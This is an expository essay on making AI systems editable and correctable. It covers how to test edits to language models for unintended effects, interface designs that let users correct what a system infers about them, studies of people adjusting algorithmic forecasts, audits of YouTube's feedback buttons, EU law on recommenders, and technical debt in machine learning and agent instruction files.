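Some benchmarks check the third set against an answer key, which can hide changes. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put 2,000 such questions to Llama 3 8B before editing it, and its answers matched the key on only about a third. On another benchmark, they made an editing method's protection of other knowledge 10,000 times weaker. Accuracy against the key went from 22.2% to 23.0%, but the edited model's most likely next token matched the original model's on only 74.1% of questions, down from 95.4%. Testers should therefore compare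 a system's answers with its own earlier ones. A different token may only mean different wording, so someone still has to judge which changes matter.

### An acceptance test

Suppose a shop's AI assistant gives customers an outdated refund period, and an engineer edits the model to correct it. In this invented test, the edit corrects the answers to 36 of the 40 questions it was meant to fix (90%) and to 28 of 40 rewordings of those questions (70%). The engineer also draws 400 unrelated requests at random from the shop's records, and the edit changes the answers to 12 of them (3%).

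These results look good until the engineer considers how common each kind of request is. The assistant receives 100,000 requests a month, and 1% of them concern the refund period. Customers use their own words, so the rewordings are the better guide to how the edit will perform:

- refund answers fixed: 100,000 × 1% × 70% = 700
- other answers altered: 100,000 × 99% × 3% = 2,970

For every customer who now gets the right refund period, about four others get a different answer to an unrelated question. Suppose the engineer reads the 12 changed answers and finds that nine are harmless rewordings and three are wrong. Three wrong answers in 400 is 0.75%, which comes to about 740 new errors a month, slightly more than the number of answers the edit fixes. Unless mistakes about refunds do much more harm than the new errors, she should reject the edit.

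She could also apply the edit only to messages that mention refunds or returns. If those make up 2% of requests and include all the intended ones, the edit can affect only 1,000 others. At the same 3% rate, it would alter about 30 of them, though the number could be higher because these requests are similar to the intended ones.

### What 400 cases can prove

A different random sample would have given somewhat different results. A 95% interval shows the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result. The table gives approximate intervals for the refund edit.

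| Test result | 95% interval | Expected number per month |
|---|---|---|
| 28 of 40 rewordings fixed | 55% to 82% | 550 to 820 answers fixed |
| 12 of 400 unrelated answers changed | 1.7% to 5.2% | 1,700 to 5,100 answers altered |
| 3 of 400 unrelated answers made wrong | 0.26% to 2.2% | 250 to 2,200 new errors |

The engineer can be confident that the edit changes more answers than it fixes, but she can't tell whether it causes more errors than it fixes. Testing more unrelated requests would help most, because the interval for those requests is the widest.

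Even if none of the 400 answers had changed, the true rate could be as high as about 3 / 400, or 0.75%, which is again about 740 requests a month. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests with no changes. These calculations also assume that the cases are independent, so ten phrasings of one question provide less evidence than ten different questions.

The researchers Park and Jo faced the same limit when they tested whether their improved editing method affected models' answers about the logical consequences of edited facts. Only nine edits in one model and eight in another had succeeded under both conditions and had suitable test questions. The scores were identical, but with so few cases, Park and Jo concluded nothing more. Comparing all the successful edits would have given larger samples, but the two conditions would then have been judged on different facts.

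### Why benchmark scores are too high

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct Llama 2 7B's wrong answers to questions. When they tested the edited models as they would any question-answering system, the average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

The new questions were only slightly harder, and success also fell sharply when the researchers retested the old benchmarks under realistic conditions. To find the cause, they varied the conditions separately. The table shows the results for ROME on Llama 3 8B. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

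| Change to the test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Usual benchmark conditions | 98.5% |
| Ordinary instructions come before the question | 93.0% |
| The model continues from its own words, not from the correct answer | 85.1% |
| A language model judges the answer, instead of a count of matching tokens | 78.3% |
| The model decides when to stop, instead of stopping at the correct answer's length | 55.6% |

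The usual test gives the model each correct token before it predicts the next, so an early mistake can't spoil the rest of the answer. It also cuts the answer off at the right length. When the edited models were left to finish their answers, they often gave the right name and then repeated it or added something false. A tolerant reader might accept some of the repetitive answers, so wrong facts don't account for all of the last drop in scores.

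Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in succession, and average success fell to about 10%. They used small open models and tested only methods that change or add weights, so their figures don't apply to edits of prompts or notes. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) reports that newer methods such as AlphaEdit also do much better on standard benchmarks than on a broader test.

Standard benchmarks also rarely include questions to which the new answer would be wrong. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to give English instead of French as the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited models also tended to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". After editing with MEMIT, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 98.2% of the edited prompts on one dataset and to 69.4% of the negated ones.

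The researchers attribute this to a shortcut that links the name to the new answer whatever the rest of the sentence means. The evidence is less uniform than they suggest, because on another dataset the same method produced the new answer for only 6.2% of negated prompts. Unedited language models can also mishandle negation, so a fair test would measure how often the original model outputs "French" for the negated prompt.

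The result of a second test is harder to dismiss. After MEMIT was used to edit Qwen 2.5 7B, the model gave the new answer 93.4% of the time, but when asked whether the corresponding statement was true, it agreed only 37.3% of the time. True-or-false questions and negated questions are easy to write, and any acceptance test for a factual edit should include some.

### Consequences that do not follow

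When a fact is edited, some other answers should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these changes ripple effects. The questions below show how to test one of their example edits, which makes London the capital of France.

| What the question tests | Question | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
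| Logical consequences | Is Paris the capital of France? | No |
| Facts about the new answer | Which river runs through the capital of France? | The Thames |
| Facts that lead to the subject | What is the capital of the country where Bordeaux is? | London |
| Other names for the subject | What is the capital of the French Republic? | London |
| Other facts about the subject | What is the currency of France? | The euro, as before |

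Another test applies when a question has several right answers. If an edit adds a brother for the musician Prince, the model should still name Tyka Nelson as his sister.

Cohen and colleagues tested only successful edits, using related questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, methods that change the weights averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy. The edited models nearly always answered correctly when a question used another name for the subject, but they were much less accurate on the edit's logical consequences, especially for well-known subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have more related facts to update.

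The model could therefore give the new capital but still name the Seine as the river. Keeping the old answer was not the most common kind of failure, though, and accounted for at most 32% of failures in samples of 200. In the rest, the model gave another wrong answer or declined to answer, so a test that checks only for the old answer will miss most failures.

Preventing unwanted changes and producing wanted ones are related problems. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 63% of the facts that should have changed to match an edit did, but 65% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same also changed. AlphaEdit produced more of the wanted changes than MEMIT, but also more unwanted ones.

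In Cohen and colleagues' study, stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the model's weights. On the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, adding a sentence that began "Imagine that" scored 29 percentage points higher on average than ROME, a weight-editing method. A developer who can supply a fact as text should try that before changing the weights.

Someone also has to decide which other facts should change as a result of an edit. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) generate test questions automatically from patterns in a database. They report performance gaps of up to 24% between edited facts and facts that follow from them, though they used small, old GPT-2 models that often failed on the edited facts too. One of their rules is that married people share a nationality, so changing the actress Valerie Hobson's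 citizenship to Australian should change her husband's as well. That rule has many exceptions, and a model that didn't change his nationality might be right. Someone who knows the subject should check generated questions before anyone uses them to reject an edit.

### Preview, gradual release and undo

A preview shows the effects of an edit before anyone accepts it. EluciDebug's arrows do this for the mail filter. For a language model, a program can run the old and edited versions on all three sets of cases and show the changed answers side by side, with the most serious changes first. The method in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* could suggest extra cases, because it predicts which facts an edit will disturb by comparing the model's activations for different facts.

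Huang and colleagues go further and let the program reject an edit. Before it changes any weights, it plans the internal values for the new fact and its consequences and checks whether they would produce the right answers. It rejects the edit if the answer for the main fact is wrong or if too many answers for the consequences are. The planning step is meant to protect facts that should stay the same, but the check doesn't cover them, so an edit that passes still needs testing on the third set.

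Gradual release, which gives the edited version to a small random group of users first, can show how people react to the new behaviour and what the system learns from their reactions. Previews can't show this because they rely on stored cases. If the refund edit went to 1% of users, it would handle about 1,000 requests in a month. Ten would concern the refund period, and about 30 others would get altered answers. That is enough to notice an edit that ruins most answers, but not to measure how well it fixes refund questions. An error that affects one request in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in those 1,000 requests, and a 95% chance of appearing within 30,000.

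Users without the edit provide a comparison over the same period, as in the randomised tests of CLEAR. In an adaptive learning system, the two groups also need separate copies of the learned state. Otherwise the system will learn from people who have the edit and apply what it learns to people who don't. The team should decide beforehand which results will stop the release, because people easily excuse a bad result after seeing it.

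Undo is also harder in a system that keeps learning. Suppose a mail filter counts its own sorting as correct unless the user moves a message. The user raises the hockey bar for "ice", and the filter then puts five baseball messages in the hockey folder, each containing "ice" once and no other listed word. She notices the problem and undoes the edit, which returns the smoothing term to 1. But "ice" has now occurred eight times in the hockey folder instead of three:

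- hockey: (1 + 8) / (10 + 205) = 0.0419
- baseball: 0.0095, the same as before the edit

The ratio is 4.4 to one, up from 2.0 before the edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole filter would remove this effect, along with everything useful the filter has learned since. If the program has kept a record of the later messages, it could instead return to the saved copy and process them again without the edit. Either way, running the three sets again shows whether the old behaviour has returned. Undoing an edit cannot recall an email that an agent has already sent, so edits that affect such actions need more testing before release.

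### Inputs that nobody tried

*Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) ranks tests by how far they go beyond the data that produced the model. The weakest tests reuse the training data. Stronger ones use new data of the same kind, and still stronger ones use data from a later period or another place. In the strongest, people search for failures, first from the outside and then with full access to the model's internals.

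The refund test used past requests from the shop's own customers, so it can't show what the edit will do when the shop opens in another country, or when a customer tries many wordings to get a refund the rules don't allow. Testing later requests and hiring people to attack the system would cover some of these cases, but both depend on what somebody thinks to try. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their tests, which don't check whether changing the capital of France also changes the population of Poland.

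*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which compares ways of altering memories in brains and language models, reports that no one can yet guarantee, in any system, that a change has no unintended effects. If even one failure would be unacceptable, as with an unauthorised payment, the developer should block the action with ordinary code outside the model, however well the change did in tests.

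## Designing for end users

An engineer can run hundreds of test requests before accepting an edit, but the owner of a mailbox won't. She needs an interface that shows what the system has inferred, lets her correct it in her own terms, quickly shows the result, and lets her undo the change.

Suppose a man reads several articles about diabetes because his mother has the disease, and his news app infers that he has it himself. He has to find the entry "has diabetes" before he can object to it. He also needs a way to say "I was reading for my mother", which a slider marked "health" doesn't allow. If his stories don't change until next week, he won't know whether the correction worked. If the correction removes all health news, including a column he enjoys, he needs a way to reverse it.

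### Explanations without a way to respond

Many products meet only some of these needs. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan et al., 2020) tested the effect of showing people a system's reasons without letting them respond. Participants imagined having to sort their boss's email and judged whether a program would help. The program was a naive Bayes filter for hockey and baseball messages, like the one in EluciDebug. Each participant reviewed its predictions for 20 emails.

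Half the participants saw an explanation that highlighted the three most influential words in each email. The researchers also varied the feedback people could give. Some gave none, some confirmed or corrected the folder, and some named three words the filter should use and the folder those words indicated. This made six groups of about 30 people each.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 180 people each time. The first filter had learned from 16 emails and was right 76.5% of the time. The second had learned from 200 and was right 94.4% of the time. The table shows how many people in each group agreed that they would feel frustrated using the filter.

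| | No feedback | Correcting folders | Suggesting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker filter, no explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Weaker filter, explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |
| Stronger filter, no explanation | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Stronger filter, explanation | 23% | 27% | 10% |

With the weaker filter, explanations increased frustration and feedback reduced it, so the most frustrated people were those who saw explanations but could not give feedback. Explanations raised frustration at least as much among people who could give feedback, although the researchers had expected the frustration to come from seeing faults and being unable to fix them. Participants' comments mostly blamed the filter's poor quality, which the highlighted words made obvious. People who saw the filter's words and could suggest better ones were about as frustrated as people who could do neither.

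With the stronger filter, the differences in frustration were small enough to be due to chance. But people who had to suggest words without seeing the filter's own words trusted it less than people who saw no explanation and gave no feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback unless they understand why the system needs it.

After the experiments, the researchers applied each person's feedback to the filter to see whether it would have helped. Suggested words raised the weaker filter's accuracy to 86.2% on average, and corrected folders raised it to 83.6%. Seeing the explanations changed these averages by less than 0.2 points. People could name useful words on this task without knowing which ones the filter relied on, so EluciDebug's controls may have helped its users more than its explanations did.

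People in every group rated the ability to give feedback as important, with averages above 6 out of 7. These ratings don't show how often they would bother to give it outside a paid study.

### Expecting the system to learn

The filter never learned while people were using it. The researchers told participants who gave feedback that the filter would use it after the 20th email, but then asked for their opinions without applying the feedback. This separated the effect of being able to give feedback from the effect of a better filter. It also means the experiments can't show how people feel once they see that a system has used or ignored their feedback.

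Many people expected the filter to improve even though they had given it nothing to learn from. With the weaker filter, 47% of those who gave no feedback thought it would do better on new emails, compared with 59% of those who corrected folders and 76% of those who suggested words. When shown an email that the filter had put in the wrong folder, 53% of those who had given no feedback thought it would now get that email right. Only 13% of them gave the correct reason for expecting no improvement, that the filter had nothing to learn from. One participant believed that "these programs get better as they function".

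Someone who believes a system doesn't learn has little reason to look for a control. If it does learn, people also need to know which of their actions count. If a news app doesn't learn from skipped stories, a reader who keeps skipping stories about diabetes will wait for a change that never comes. If it does, he may teach it things he didn't intend. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend telling people how the system uses their feedback, though they did not test whether this corrects the misunderstanding.

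### Accepting an algorithm that people can adjust

People often refuse to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it predicts better than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept such an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts.

Their participants predicted how American high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student, and earned more for accurate forecasts. Before starting, they chose whether to rely on themselves or on a statistical model, whose forecasts they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. If they chose the model, some had to use its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust each one by a limited amount.

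Two later studies repeated the test with other tasks. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021) used share prices in a simulated market, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) used hourly bicycle rentals.

| Experiment | Chose the fixed model | Chose the adjustable model | Largest adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
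| Dietvorst and colleagues, first experiment | 32% | 76% | 10 percentiles |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second experiment | 47% | 71% | 10 percentiles |
| The same | 47% | 71% | 5 percentiles |
| The same | 47% | 68% | 2 percentiles |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | 44% | 69% | €5 |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 51% | 74% | 50 bicycles |

The effect is consistent, and the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. On average, people who could move a forecast by up to ten percentiles moved it by five, and those limited to two percentiles moved it by 1.3.

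In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 people use the model for ten forecasts before choosing a method for ten more. People who could adjust the first forecasts were more satisfied and had a higher opinion of the model relative to themselves. For the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model without adjustment, compared with 12% of those who could not adjust the first forecasts. However, the people who could not adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how large their own errors would be.

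Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether explaining the model would do as much as letting people adjust it. Half their participants saw curves and charts showing how each of six inputs, such as temperature and time of day, affected the model's forecasts. Among participants who then had to choose, 64% of those who had seen the charts chose the model, compared with 60% of those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People saw the charts only once, before they knew they would have to make a choice. The researchers estimate that detecting an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed would take about 1,300 people. Letting people adjust the model clearly did more than this explanation, but a more interactive explanation might do better.

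These results apply only partly to modifiable forms, because people in the experiments adjusted a finished forecast, whereas an edit changes what the system works from. One group in the study by Gubaydullina and colleagues had control closer to an edit. They could choose among four settings for how strongly the algorithm weighed market sentiment, but could not change its forecasts. In this group, 58% chose the algorithm, compared with 44% of those with no control. With only about 50 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. The people who had settings also chose only once, before making any forecasts. More people might accept the algorithm if the setting had a preview, like the arrows in EluciDebug.

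### When reassurance is justified

Being able to adjust a forecast by up to two percentiles gives people very little control. Moving every forecast by the full amount in the right direction would reduce the average error from 17.5 percentiles to about 15.5 at best. Yet this option persuaded many people to use the model, so they must have valued having some say for its own sake.

The reassurance helped them in this case because the model's forecasts were more accurate than their own. The table shows the average error in the second round of the third experiment.

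| Method chosen | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| The model's forecasts unchanged | 18.2 |
| The model's forecasts, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| The model's forecasts, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| The person's own forecasts | 24.5 |

People chose their own methods, so differences in skill may account for part of the gap. Small adjustments made no clear difference to accuracy, but they kept people using forecasts that were much better than their own.

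Letting people adjust recommendations can also make them more confident without making them more accurate. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, offered 292 people a choice between recommendations from an algorithm and from another person, and told them that both were equally accurate. When people had to accept the recommendation unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised this by seven percentage points, and their confidence in their predictions rose from 41 to 48 out of 100. But their changes made the predictions less accurate, and they were less likely to change the recommendations with the largest errors. An operator therefore can't assume that people who can adjust recommendations will catch the system's worst mistakes.

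Some people improve on a model's predictions. In the bicycle experiment, 68 of the 280 participants were more accurate than the algorithm, and all but one had access to its predictions. On average, though, even people who could change the predictions freely were off by 100 bicycles, compared with about 80 for the model alone.

The case for allowing only small adjustments depends on the model being more accurate than the user. A model may predict a fact such as a student's rank better than a person can, but readers are the authority on what they want to read. A control that barely changes a news feed may keep readers content, but it leaves them with stories they don't want, so it mainly benefits the operator.

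It also matters that a control does what users are told it does. Dietvorst's participants knew how far they could move a forecast, and their adjustments worked as described, whereas the sham popularity slider just shuffled a Twitter feed. Hsu and colleagues compared four reasons why such a slider might please people: they expected it to work, they enjoyed clicking, they liked having the option, or they found the shuffled feed more interesting. Only the first matched the results. That satisfaction comes from unearned trust in the operator.

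### Buttons that leave the feed much as it was

YouTube has several buttons for rejecting videos. In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published an audit of them based on data from 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers shared nearly 568 million recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022, according to the part of Mozilla's summary reproduced in infoDOCKET's *YouTube's 'Dislike' Button Doesn't Do What You Think* (2022). The researchers used a machine learning model to judge how similar videos were, so they could study what people were recommended after rejecting one.

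Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of unwanted recommendations that each control prevented:

- "Don't recommend channel": 43%
- removing a video from the watch history: 29%
- "Dislike": 12%
- "Not interested": 11%

Someone who pressed "Not interested" would therefore still receive 89 of every 100 unwanted recommendations. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, the overview of the audit, also describes a survey of 2,757 participants. People felt that the controls did not change their recommendations at all, and many were trying to influence them by trial and error. The controls did have an effect, but it was so small that people could hardly have noticed it.

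Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) reported more favourable results in a later audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Their automated accounts watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used a single control to try to remove that topic from their recommendations. The "Not interested" button worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average, though it had little effect on the recommendations beside a video. In a survey of 300 American users, 44% did not know the button existed.

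Both results may be right. YouTube may have improved the button between the audits, and the audits measured different things. An automated account will keep pressing a button long after most people would give up. Designers should therefore measure what a control achieves when people use it as often as they normally would. Neither audit covers readable lists of interests such as Instagram's, and the main figures on those still come from Meta.

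Operators can't rely on complaints to find weak controls. *The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings* (2018), the earlier experiment on sham sliders by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people often blamed themselves when a feed did not match their settings. It also found that using the existing controls on their own social media feeds had little effect on people's satisfaction, and that they often resorted to tricks such as scrolling quickly to find what they wanted.

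### Finding the control

Even a working control is useless to someone who can't find it. Judy Kay's group, which had argued for scrutable systems, ran into this problem with a series of web-based teaching programs. Of the 113 students who registered for the first version, 29% explored how it adapted to them, and 27% of those, about nine students, checked what it had added or left out.

Czarkowski and Kay (2003) tested a redesigned version, Tutor3, in *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*. Students answered eight questions, such as whether they wanted to learn the material or revise it, and the program added or removed passages to suit them. A link at the bottom of each adapted page, "How was this page adapted to you?", led to a copy of the page with added passages in green and removed ones in red. Students could change their answers at any time.

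Five people tried it, playing an invented student named Fred. All five understood that the answers determined what they saw. Three needed help to find the link to the explanation, one found it unaided, and a browser fault opened the explanation automatically for the fifth. After filling in the questions, one person believed that Fred could not influence the adaptation, and two others were unsure how or whether he could, although a message at the top of the screen explained this. When they later had to change an answer, four managed it and one could not find the questions again.

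One of the people who missed the link, a computer science student, instead changed an answer and returned to the lesson to look for differences. This revealed the passages that had appeared but not the ones that had disappeared. People who edit a feed also can't see what the system has stopped recommending. A preview should therefore list what an edit removes as well as what it adds.

A test with five people can reveal a badly placed link, but it can't estimate how many users would miss it. The task was also easier than most, because Tutor3 stored only what students had told it and inferred nothing. The man reading about diabetes would have to find an entry he never wrote in a place he might not know existed. A link beside the story that the entry affects, with a label such as "Why am I seeing this?", would at least show him where to start looking.

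### People who cannot say what they want changed

The users discussed so far knew what was wrong, but some people only feel that their feed has become dull. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, interviewed 12 daily users of the Chinese apps Xiaohongshu and Douyin, all of whom had noticed repetition. Nine wanted something different but could not say what. Eight kept scrolling, and four opened the search box and gave up. "I literally don't know what to type," one of them said.

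Xie and Qi built a program called RED-REC for people in this position. After about 20 posts, it shows a button that opens a description of the feed, such as "about 75% food and fashion", and a note of any other subject the user has lingered on. The user can then pick from three or four choices, such as more travel, less food or a surprise, or type a reply. The program asks at most one further question, then replaces 20% to 30% of the posts each time the feed refreshes.

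They compared it with an ordinary chat box that used the same language model but opened with "How can I help you?" Fourteen people tried each version for 15 minutes.

| | RED-REC | Chat box |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects browsed, on average | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Characters typed, median | 0 | 73 |
| Time to reach a new kind of content, on average | 89 seconds | 247 seconds |
| Sense of control, out of 7 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

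Only half of the people with the chat box opened it in the first five minutes. Some of the others had not noticed it, and some did not know what to say. Choices also seemed to help people form their own requests. Nearly everyone used only the choices at first, but four of the nine who returned for a third round typed something.

The experiment can't show which part of RED-REC helped, because its users received a description, ready-made choices and a program that spoke first, while the other group had none of these. The researchers had also filled about 80% of each starting feed with two or three subjects, so the feeds were repetitive and the program's description was bound to sound right. A real feed might have a less obvious fault. Both researchers work for Xiaohongshu. People who browse more subjects in 15 minutes may not like the feed better a month later.

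Still, the design addresses a weakness of every editable profile, which is that people have to know what to edit. Reacting to "75% food and fashion" is easier than describing one's own taste. But whoever writes the choices influences what people ask for. An operator that wants longer visits could offer many kinds of new content but never a shorter feed, so the text box needs to be available from the start.

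The timing of help also matters. Nine of the 12 people interviewed preferred a program that offered help after several minutes of browsing. They saw little point in a program that waited for them to ask, and one that commented after every refresh felt like "someone looking over my shoulder".

### What European law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the part of the interface where the content appears. Small businesses are exempt. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling.

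These rules require much less than a modifiable form. A platform can comply by offering a feed in date order, without showing people what it has inferred about them or letting them correct those inferences. The rules also cover only platforms that publish content, so they don't apply to a private mail filter.

A court case has already dealt with how long a user's choice should last. Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed without profiling, but switched them back to the profiled feed when they left that page or reopened the app. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easier to reach and to preserve the user's choice. The order came in interim proceedings brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, and Meta said it would appeal.

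The right to correct personal data applies more widely. The General Data Protection Regulation has replaced the 1995 directive that Kay cited. Article 16 entitles people to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay, and to have incomplete data completed. An organisation normally has a month to respond to a request.

Whether an inference is inaccurate depends on what it is supposed to record. In the 2017 Nowak case, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a candidate's exam answers are personal data, but that the right to correction does not let the candidate fix wrong answers afterwards, because they accurately record what the candidate knew on the day. By the same reasoning, the man who read about diabetes could not demand that his news app change a true record of the articles he opened. He would have a much stronger case for correcting the false entry "has diabetes".

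A legal request is a poor substitute for an edit button, since a user may wait a month for a correction they could make themselves in seconds. Even after the entry is corrected, their recommendations may not change if the system has learned the same information in another form.

### A checklist for end-user interfaces

Some of these recommendations rest on experiments, while others are design judgement, meaning that they are reasonable but largely untested.

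| What the interface should do | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Offer a way to respond wherever it shows the system's reasons | Experiment, with a filter that made many mistakes |
| Show the system's current reasons before asking for detailed corrections | Experiment, though only one comparison was clear |
| Let people adjust a result, even slightly | Several experiments, all on forecasting |
| Tell people how much a control can change | Design judgement |
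| Tell people which of their actions the system learns from | Experiments show the misunderstanding, but the remedy is design judgement |
| Offer a few choices to people who don't know what to ask for, and keep a box for typing | One small experiment by a company's own staff |
| Put the way in beside the item it affects | Design judgement, prompted by watching five people |
| Show what a change removes as well as what it adds | Design judgement, prompted by watching one person |
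| Accept corrections in the user's own words, and show how the system understood them | Design judgement |
| Show a result in the same session, or give a date for it | Design judgement |
| Offer undo, and warn people if the system has since learned from the change | Design judgement |
| Keep a choice until the person withdraws it | Design judgement, and a Dutch court order for Meta's feeds |
| Judge a control by what it changes in ordinary use, not by satisfaction | Experiments with sham controls, and audits of YouTube |

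## Designing for developers and maintainers

A mailbox owner edits only her own filter, but a change by the company that runs the system can reach every mailbox at once. Developers make such changes while building the system, and maintainers make them later, after it has learned more and accumulated more edits.

A developer who wants an assistant to give shorter answers might try a written instruction, a steering vector and some extra training. To compare them fairly, he needs access to the model's internals and a way to run each control several times on the same requests, starting from the same saved copy of the model. If a maintainer finds two years later that the answers are too short, she needs to know which control is active, who set its strength and why, how it performed in tests, and how to turn it off without breaking whatever now depends on it.

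### Tools for looking inside a network

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) classifies tools for working inside neural networks by what people can do with them. Inspecting means reading internal values without changing them. Steering means adjusting the network's behaviour by degrees, and editing means making a targeted change to an activation or a weight, such as switching off one component. Steering also counts as editing in the broader sense of making changes through a modifiable form.

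The researchers use this scheme to describe 11 existing interfaces. Ten let people inspect a network, and seven let them steer or edit it. Most serve experts, such as safety researchers and auditors, and several are browsers for sparse autoencoder features. Only three are for lay users, and two of those only display information. The third, TalkTuner, shows users the demographic attributes a chatbot has inferred about them and lets them change those inferences. The 11 interfaces are examples rather than a complete list, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

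Assistant Axis, one of the expert tools, shows two conversations with the same model side by side. The model runs normally in one, while in the other the program caps the model's activations along a direction associated with behaving like a helpful assistant. A developer worried that the model will drift into another personality during a long conversation can type the same messages into both and see whether the cap prevents the drift. One pair of conversations could differ by chance, so the tool is better for forming a hypothesis than for testing one.

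Huang and colleagues classify this cap as editing in one place and describe capping as steering in another. Whether a change outlasts the run matters more to a maintainer than what it is called. Removing the cap restores the original model, because the weights never changed. None of the 11 interfaces works on the weights, so a developer who wants a lasting change has to use a separate method, such as ROME, and record it separately.

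Biecek and Samek cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists often misinterpreted the output of interpretability tools and became too confident in their models. An interface for experts should therefore make interpretations easy to test. If a developer labels a feature "refund requests", the tool could offer to turn the feature up on a fresh set of messages and on messages about something else, then save both results with the label.

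### Why one change affects the rest

Programmers use "technical debt", a metaphor Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992, to describe the extra work that shortcuts taken now will create later. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued that learned systems run up extra debt that is hard to see in the code. They drew on experience with working systems and acknowledged that the metaphor provides no way to measure the debt.

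When an engineer adds, removes or alters one input to a machine learning model, retraining may change the weight of every other input. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" calls this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Ordinary software limits the problem by dividing a program into parts with fixed boundaries, but a model mixes all its inputs together.

Corrections to a model's output can cause the same trouble. Suppose a model predicts that parcels will arrive ten minutes earlier than they do, and another team adds ten minutes to each prediction. A year later, a developer fixes the model, which makes the whole system worse because every prediction is now ten minutes too late. Sculley and colleagues recommend building such corrections into the original model where possible, so that nobody has to remember a second layer.

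The developer in this example could have asked the other team, but often nobody knows who uses a model's output. If a program writes its predictions to a shared file, other programs can start reading them without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues call these programs undeclared consumers and recommend access controls that require each program to register before it can read the predictions.

Old inputs and code left in a system are a further risk. A company may change its product numbers and give the model both the old and the new ones during the transition. The model then keeps using the old numbers for some products until someone deletes the code that supplies them. Sculley and colleagues also mention Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code still in its system. Maintainers therefore need a way to find edits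 that are no longer useful, as well as those that cause complaints.

Later research supports the general picture. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) cites studies finding that companies putting machine learning to use have more difficulty with data, integration and daily operation than with modelling. In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) took 31 known kinds of debt and worked out what each would look like in AI agents. They expect faults to spread further in agent systems because agents share memories, call outside tools and act on one another's results. Their mapping is an argument from earlier literature, so maintainers can use it to decide where to look but not to estimate how often each problem occurs.

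### Instruction files without an owner

More direct evidence comes from the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, collected 3,387 of these files from 1,000 projects. Many projects keep several because different agents read different files. Dawarich, a program for tracking location history, has one file that tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with a tool called Prettier and another that tells them to use Biome. Two agents could therefore format the same code differently even if both followed their instructions.

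The researchers compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different files in the same project. In 62 pairs (16%), an agent would behave differently depending on which file it read. Some of these differences may be deliberate, since half of all the pairs covered different parts of the project. But a maintainer would have trouble finding the unintended ones. The two most common kinds of file usually covered nearly the same topics, but fewer than a third of their headings matched, so someone who updates "Running tests" in one file may not notice "Test commands" in the other.

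Shanto and colleagues found only one recorded change in about 40% of the files whose history they examined. This seems to conflict with *Agent READMEs* (2025), which studied 2,303 such files and found that developers actively maintain them, though it also found them long and hard to read. The findings may differ because Shanto and colleagues took their histories from changes that coding agents had proposed, which would have left out many changes that people made directly. A file with one recorded change is therefore not necessarily out of date.

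The instruction files rarely help a newcomer learn the reasons for their rules. On average across the four formats, 19% named an owner or contact, and 27% explained when to update the instructions. A typical file had one recorded author, so those reasons may be lost if that person leaves.

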